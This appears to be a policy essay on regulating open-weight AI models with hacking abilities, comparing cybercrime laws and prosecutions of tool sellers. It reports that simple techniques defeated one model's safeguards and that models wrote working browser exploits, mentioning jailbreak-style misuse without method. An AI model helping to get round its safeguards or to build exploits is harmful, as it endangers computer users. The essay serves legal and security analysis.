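The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting back to the day a public closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the real gap could be greater, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

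The lag is longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). AISI's December tests suggest that the gap has broadly held. On three new simulated networks, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

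Suppose a legislature banned models above a certain hacking ability, and police could enforce the ban only against the large companies that sell closed models. On these figures, an open-weight model with the banned ability would appear within about half a year of the first closed one. If the closed companies stopped just below the limit, open-weight developers might slow down too, since they learn partly by imitating the leaders. But someone would eventually exceed the limit, because the leading companies' models would no longer be improving at hacking. Moonshot and Z.ai are large and easy to find, but they are in China, where American and British police can't arrest anyone.

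These models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a full attempt on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, against about $85 with the closed models in the comparison. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

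A criminal may not need to alter an open-weight model, and an offence of altering one would not cover someone who uses it as released. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, which does not sell models, also found that safeguards did little to hinder it when it tested earlier open-weight models.

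### When a tool becomes a crime

Legislators faced a similar problem with hacking tools, which security testers also use. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, requires countries to outlaw making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if the person doing so intends it to be used for that purpose.

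The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's commentary on the treaty, the drafters first considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but decided that prosecutors would almost never be able to prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also considered and rejected covering every tool and letting the maker's intent decide the case.

The British Parliament later did something close to what the drafters had rejected when it added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act through the *Police and Justice Act 2006*. The section, under *Computer misuse offences*, applies to any "article", including any program or data, and otherwise makes liability depend on the defendant's state of mind.

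| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Computer Misuse Act, section 3A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which tools | Those designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Any program or data |
| Making one | A crime if the maker intends criminal use | The same |
| Supplying one | A crime if the supplier intends criminal use | A crime if the supplier intends criminal use or believes it likely |
| Having one | A crime if the holder intends criminal use | No crime in itself, but obtaining one for criminal use is |
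| Security testing | Exempt | No express exemption |

Countries may opt out of most of Article 6, so even parties to the treaty don't all have the same offence.

The British wording fits AI better than the treaty's. An altered model can still translate letters and plan holidays, so a defence lawyer could argue that it isn't "primarily" for crime. A prosecutor would answer that the treaty also covers tools adapted for crime, and that the defendant adapted the model for no other reason. This argument wouldn't arise under section 3A. If a student trains a model on stolen passwords so that a friend can break into accounts, the model's other uses make no difference.

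Neither law easily covers someone who posts an altered model without caring how it is used. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to judge whether a supplier believed criminal use was likely by looking at what the tool does and what thought the suspect gave to its users. A supplier who sent the tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is in a better position than one who posted it openly. But open-source developers normally post their work openly, so doing so is weak evidence on its own. A legislature could extend the offence to recklessness, but that would worry many honest people.

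The charge also affects the sentence. Making or supplying a hacking tool carries at most two years in prison in Britain, while making or supplying an article for fraud carries up to ten. Someone who sells a chatbot for writing fake bank emails could face the longer maximum, and anyone who possesses it for use in fraud also commits a crime.

### Convicted by their own advertisements

Prosecutors have convicted several people for selling hacking tools, mostly by using the sellers' own writing as evidence. Colton Grubbs, from Kentucky, sold a program called LuminosityLink for $40. Buyers could use it to read files on other people's computers, record keystrokes and switch on webcams. Grubbs had claimed it was a legitimate product for system administrators, who do use remote-access software every day.

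His marketing made this hard to believe. CyberScoop reports that he advertised in the "hacking tools and programs" section of a hacking forum and stressed that the program could install itself without the computer owner noticing. SiliconANGLE (2018) reports that he also answered customers' private questions about controlling victims' computers without detection. Grubbs pleaded guilty and admitted knowing that some customers would use the program on people who had not consented. The US Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes* announced his sentence, which also covered money laundering and removing property to stop agents from seizing it.

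His revenue may still have outweighed the prison term. Europol counted more than 8,600 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2018), which at $40 each comes to about $344,000. The attacker in the earlier examples, who would pay $300 to avoid a day in prison, would pay about $274,000 to avoid 30 months. Confiscating the proceeds may therefore matter as much to a seller as the prison term.

Taylor Huddleston's case was less clear-cut at first. According to The Hacker News (2018), he began work on a program called NanoCore in 2012, hoping to offer cheap remote management to schools, businesses and parents. He then sold it for $25 on forums popular with cybercriminals. Buyers used it to infect or try to infect more than 100,000 computers, and Huddleston admitted in his guilty plea that he intended his products for malicious use, according to the US Department of Justice. The department's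 *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* reports that he received 33 months for aiding and abetting intrusions. The Hacker News called it a rare American case against someone for making and selling malware rather than attacking with it.

Aiding and abetting normally requires somebody to have committed the main crime. Under section 3A, a prosecutor could charge the maker before any customer had attacked anyone, which is more useful for a dangerous model. Prosecutors also use the section alongside ordinary hacking charges. The Crown Prosecution Service lists as an example the two-year sentence of Lewys Martin, who had attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities as well as breaking section 3A.

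Grubbs and Huddleston both pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what separates a legitimate remote-access tool from a criminal one. A seller of criminal tools has to attract criminals, which is hard to do without leaving evidence of who the product is for. Someone who gives away an altered model with a one-line description leaves much less evidence.

### Catching people who use or sell criminal AI

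Criminal chatbots went on sale in 2023. One of the first, WormGPT, offered subscribers help with malware and fraudulent emails. That August, the journalist Brian Krebs identified its main developer as a young Portuguese programmer, partly by tracing a username he had used elsewhere. The service closed soon afterwards, faster than an extradition would have been, and its operators blamed the publicity. Others soon took over the name. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two later products called WormGPT. One passed its customers' requests to Grok, a commercial model, while the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model. Investigators could ask Grok's owner for the first seller's account records, but the second seller needed no account with Mixtral's developer.

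In December 2024 Microsoft instead brought a civil suit in a Virginia court against ten unnamed defendants from a group it calls Storm-2139. The group had used stolen access keys to get into Microsoft's AI service and resold the access to people who wanted forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members then speculated about who the defendants were, and some wrote to the company's lawyers to blame other members. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

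The civil suit disrupted the group without requiring an arrest or proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Microsoft had an obvious reason to sue because it ran the service under attack. No company would have had as obvious a reason to sue a group that had altered an open-weight model on its own machines.

In Japan, where making a computer virus is itself a crime, a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man in October 2024 of creating ransomware with the help of generative AI. He had no particular technical training and had put the program together from the answers of several free chatbots. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Police found the malware on his computer after arresting him for obtaining a SIM card with false identity documents. Investigators knew of no damage from the malware, so they might never have discovered it without that unrelated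 arrest.

The best-known prosecutions over AI-generated child abuse images concern the pictures rather than the software that made them. Hugh Nelson, from Bolton, turned photographs of real children into abuse images for paying customers, and offered his services to an undercover police officer. An English judge sentenced him to 18 years in October 2024. That year, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of such images using Stable Diffusion, a free image model. Instagram had reported his account after he allegedly sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy. A judge later dismissed on constitutional grounds the charge of possessing the images at home, but not the charges of producing and sending them, and prosecutors appealed.

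All of these people came to attention through customers, strangers or an unrelated crime, and none because an investigator noticed a model or program being built. An offence based on purpose would therefore be useful mainly once police already had a suspect.

### Working through other companies

Small developers are hard to find, but most of them depend on companies that are easier to find. A legislature could put duties on the firm that releases the original weights, the sites that host altered versions, and the companies that rent out chips or process payments.

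The company releasing an open-weight model has the most control over it, but loses nearly all of that control on the day of release. After that, as AISI points out, the company can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Its legal duty therefore has to apply before release. A law could require the company to test how dangerous the model would be in a criminal's hands without its safeguards, and to delay or withhold it if it is too dangerous. Even a three-month delay would give defenders time to fix the flaws already found with a closed model of similar ability.

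Companies can also make the model itself less dangerous. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This is a welcome precedent, but AISI still found the model about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Perhaps the reduction was too small, or it removed a skill those networks didn't require. Other developers do less. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks in its tests (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

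American or European rules on releasing models would bind Amazon more reliably than Moonshot or Z.ai. Governments could forbid domestic sites to host a foreign model that had not passed the tests. Most businesses would obey, but a determined criminal would download the model from a site abroad.

A hosting site can take down an altered model and give police the uploader's records. Copies will survive elsewhere, but they may be harder to find, which seems to put off casual users. Payment companies can also put pressure on hosting sites. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that imitated real people, after its card processor had cut it off and other payment companies had objected to its content. The ban did not require prosecutors to identify any uploaders. But payment companies act on their own lawyers' advice rather than a court's ruling, and they may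 cut off sites over lawful material that embarrasses them.

Payment firms can do nothing about a model that its maker gives away, but cloud providers might be able to help, at least with the largest models. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding the model takes at least 18 H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Few criminals own that many, and those who rent them leave a record of their name, payment and IP address if the provider has to keep one. The 2024 Senate bill would have required providers to keep such records on foreign customers.

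Checking the identity of customers who rent chips would mainly buy time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. Work that needs a rack of rented chips now may run on a gaming computer within a year. Customers can also lie about who they are or use somebody else's account, as Storm-2139 did.

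### Objections from open developers and security researchers

Open-source developers argue that these measures would burden many useful projects to inconvenience a few criminals. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody else can change or discontinue the model it depends on. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Even Fasano and colleagues, who are alarmed by GLM-5.3, acknowledge that its abilities can help network defenders.

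The severity of the danger is also disputed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. The weights of GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level, had been public for over a month, and Lambert had seen little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical security flaws then emerged, which some people named "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the argument, though nervously, and points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, the attacker would also have to get people to visit a malicious website.

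A month with few reported attacks is weak evidence either way, because victims can take much longer than a month to discover a break-in and may never learn which model the intruder used. A rise in reported flaws may mean that defenders are using AI to find them before attackers do, which would be good.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, money would be better spent on repairing software than on chasing altered models. That seems right for abilities that are already public, but it doesn't mean companies should be free to release the next model, which may pose dangers that are harder to fix, such as helping someone design a disease.

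Security researchers have a narrower and better complaint. They need to build attack tools to test defences, and whether they are prosecuted under section 3A depends on how a prosecutor reads their intentions. When the Crown Prosecution Service updated its guidance in 2020, the CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) objected that only a change in the law could reassure them. A researcher who trains a model to write malware for testing a detector would be in the same position.

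Parliament could meet most of this objection by copying the Budapest Convention's exemption for authorised testing into any new AI offence. The exemption would also need to cover research on the model itself, because a researcher studying how dangerous an altered model is may not be testing anyone's network. Criminals would claim to be researchers, as the spies who deceived Claude did, but a real researcher can usually name an employer or provide a client's permission or a research plan written before the investigation began.
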